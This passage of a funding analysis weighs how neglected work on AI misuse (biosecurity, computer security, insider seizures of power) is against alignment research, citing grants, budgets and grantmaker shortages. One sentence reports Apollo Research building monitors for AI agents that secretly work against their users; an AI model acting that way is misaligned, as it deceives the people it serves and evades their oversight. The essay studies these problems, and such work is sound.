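- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, describes four areas of work in OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Two of them are preventing engineered pandemics and protecting critical computer systems. Another is keeping AI models under human control. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list, so nobody outside can tell how it has divided the money.

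Both problems still receive little money by the standards of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave about twenty times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

### What counts as work on misuse

These totals leave out most of the money that governments and businesses spend on protection against attacks. In the worked example, misuse stopped being the higher priority once it had received about 42 per cent as much work as alignment. If Coefficient Giving's 2025 totals stand in for work on the two problems, with $351 million for alignment and the $65 million given to biosecurity for misuse, that threshold is $147 million. Another $82 million of relevant work by anyone else would then have put alignment first.

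That isn't much by government standards. To take invented figures, if one government spends $5 billion a year on biodefence and 2 per cent of it helps against attacks planned with AI, that is $100 million. The calculation is crude, because the formula uses all the work ever done on a problem, not one year's spending, and because it ignores the other funders. But it shows that the ranking can depend on whether we count a small part of an existing budget.

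The same question of what to count arises on a larger scale with ordinary computer security, which businesses pay for whether or not their attackers use AI. If all of it counts, misuse by hackers is far from neglected. A sensible test is whether the work would still help against an attacker with a much better AI system. A hospital that learns to install updates within hours is safer against any hacker, while a filter that recognises only last year's malicious software may do little against a new attack.

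Both problems look less neglected when company safety teams are counted, because the same companies train models to behave well and build filters against misuse. There is no public breakdown of what they spend on each.

Biodefence and computer security budgets do almost nothing to make insider misuse less neglected, because insiders may control the agencies and teams that spend them. Few people study insider misuse directly. The 2025 headcount includes eight people at Forethought, who also work on other subjects. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, one of the funders on Manifund's list, names the concentration of power as an interest, but it expects to give only about $10 million in 2026 across everything it supports.

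Work on preventing hacking by outsiders already gets a great deal of money, work on preventing biological attacks gets a moderate amount, much of it from governments, and work on preventing seizures of power by insiders gets very little. Funders who ask how neglected "misuse" is may therefore get opposite answers, depending on which kind of misuse they mean.

### Do companies pay for one problem and not the other?

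Nielsen's argument for external alignment depends on the claim that the market supplies alignment but not society's defences. Yet Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever to an alignment organisation. Philanthropists should struggle to find good alignment projects if companies are already paying for all the research that matters. Coefficient Giving may have chosen badly, but its staff evidently think companies are leaving important work undone.

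The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025. The fund has £27 million and has announced its first 60 awards. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and charities. Companies will pay for some alignment research outside their own organisations, but here they have shared the cost with taxpayers and donors.

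Companies already pay for filters, outside testing and bounties to prevent misuse of their own products, because an attack planned with a company's chatbot could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Companies have also paid for a little work that protects people from other developers' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects after calls for proposals that included biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One project, at the California Institute of Technology, uses AI to detect proteins that imitate known biological threats. Another, at Apollo Research, builds monitors for AI agents that secretly work against their users, so not all of the money went to work on misuse. The fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is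 winding down.

Nvidia promised in October 2026 to give British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. That is far more than the industry fund has given in total, but Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on and benefits if customers trust agents.

The OpenAI Foundation could become a larger exception, because its wealth comes from the commercial success of AI and two of its focus areas are defences for society. But it is a charity, so its grants reflect what the owners of a successful AI company may choose to give away rather than what competition forces companies to buy.

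The evidence supports a narrower version of Nielsen's claim. Companies pay for work on either problem when that work makes their own products easier to sell or protects them from blame. They lose this incentive when someone else's model causes the harm or when safety makes a product less useful.

### Work with no buyer

Companies have little financial incentive to work on several misuse problems. Early warning of a new virus benefits everyone, but no company can charge the whole public for it. A DNA supplier pays to screen its orders, but most of the people this protects are not its customers. A developer that gives away a model's weights can't bill users for safeguards, and many users want to modify the model freely. An AI company has little commercial reason to limit the power of its own executives, or to offend a government that is an important customer.

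Funding for alignment has gaps as well. Hendrycks notes that power-averse models might be less valuable to buyers, especially in war. Companies also have less reason to pay for research that could delay a product. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, but a company that pays for its own tests also decides how thorough they are.

A donor who wants to fund what the market neglects should look at individual projects, since both misuse and alignment have good candidates. Some work on insider misuse seems the most neglected, because companies and governments both have reasons not to fund it.

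However, those projects may be held back by a shortage of grantmakers rather than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on very few advisers to find and check projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could expect to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders together have only about 140 people working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving.

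Founders are scarce too. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes grants, publishes a list of projects it would pay someone to start. In November 2026, all ten projects on the list were in biosecurity. Someone who could run one of them might do more to reduce misuse than a donor giving another million dollars.
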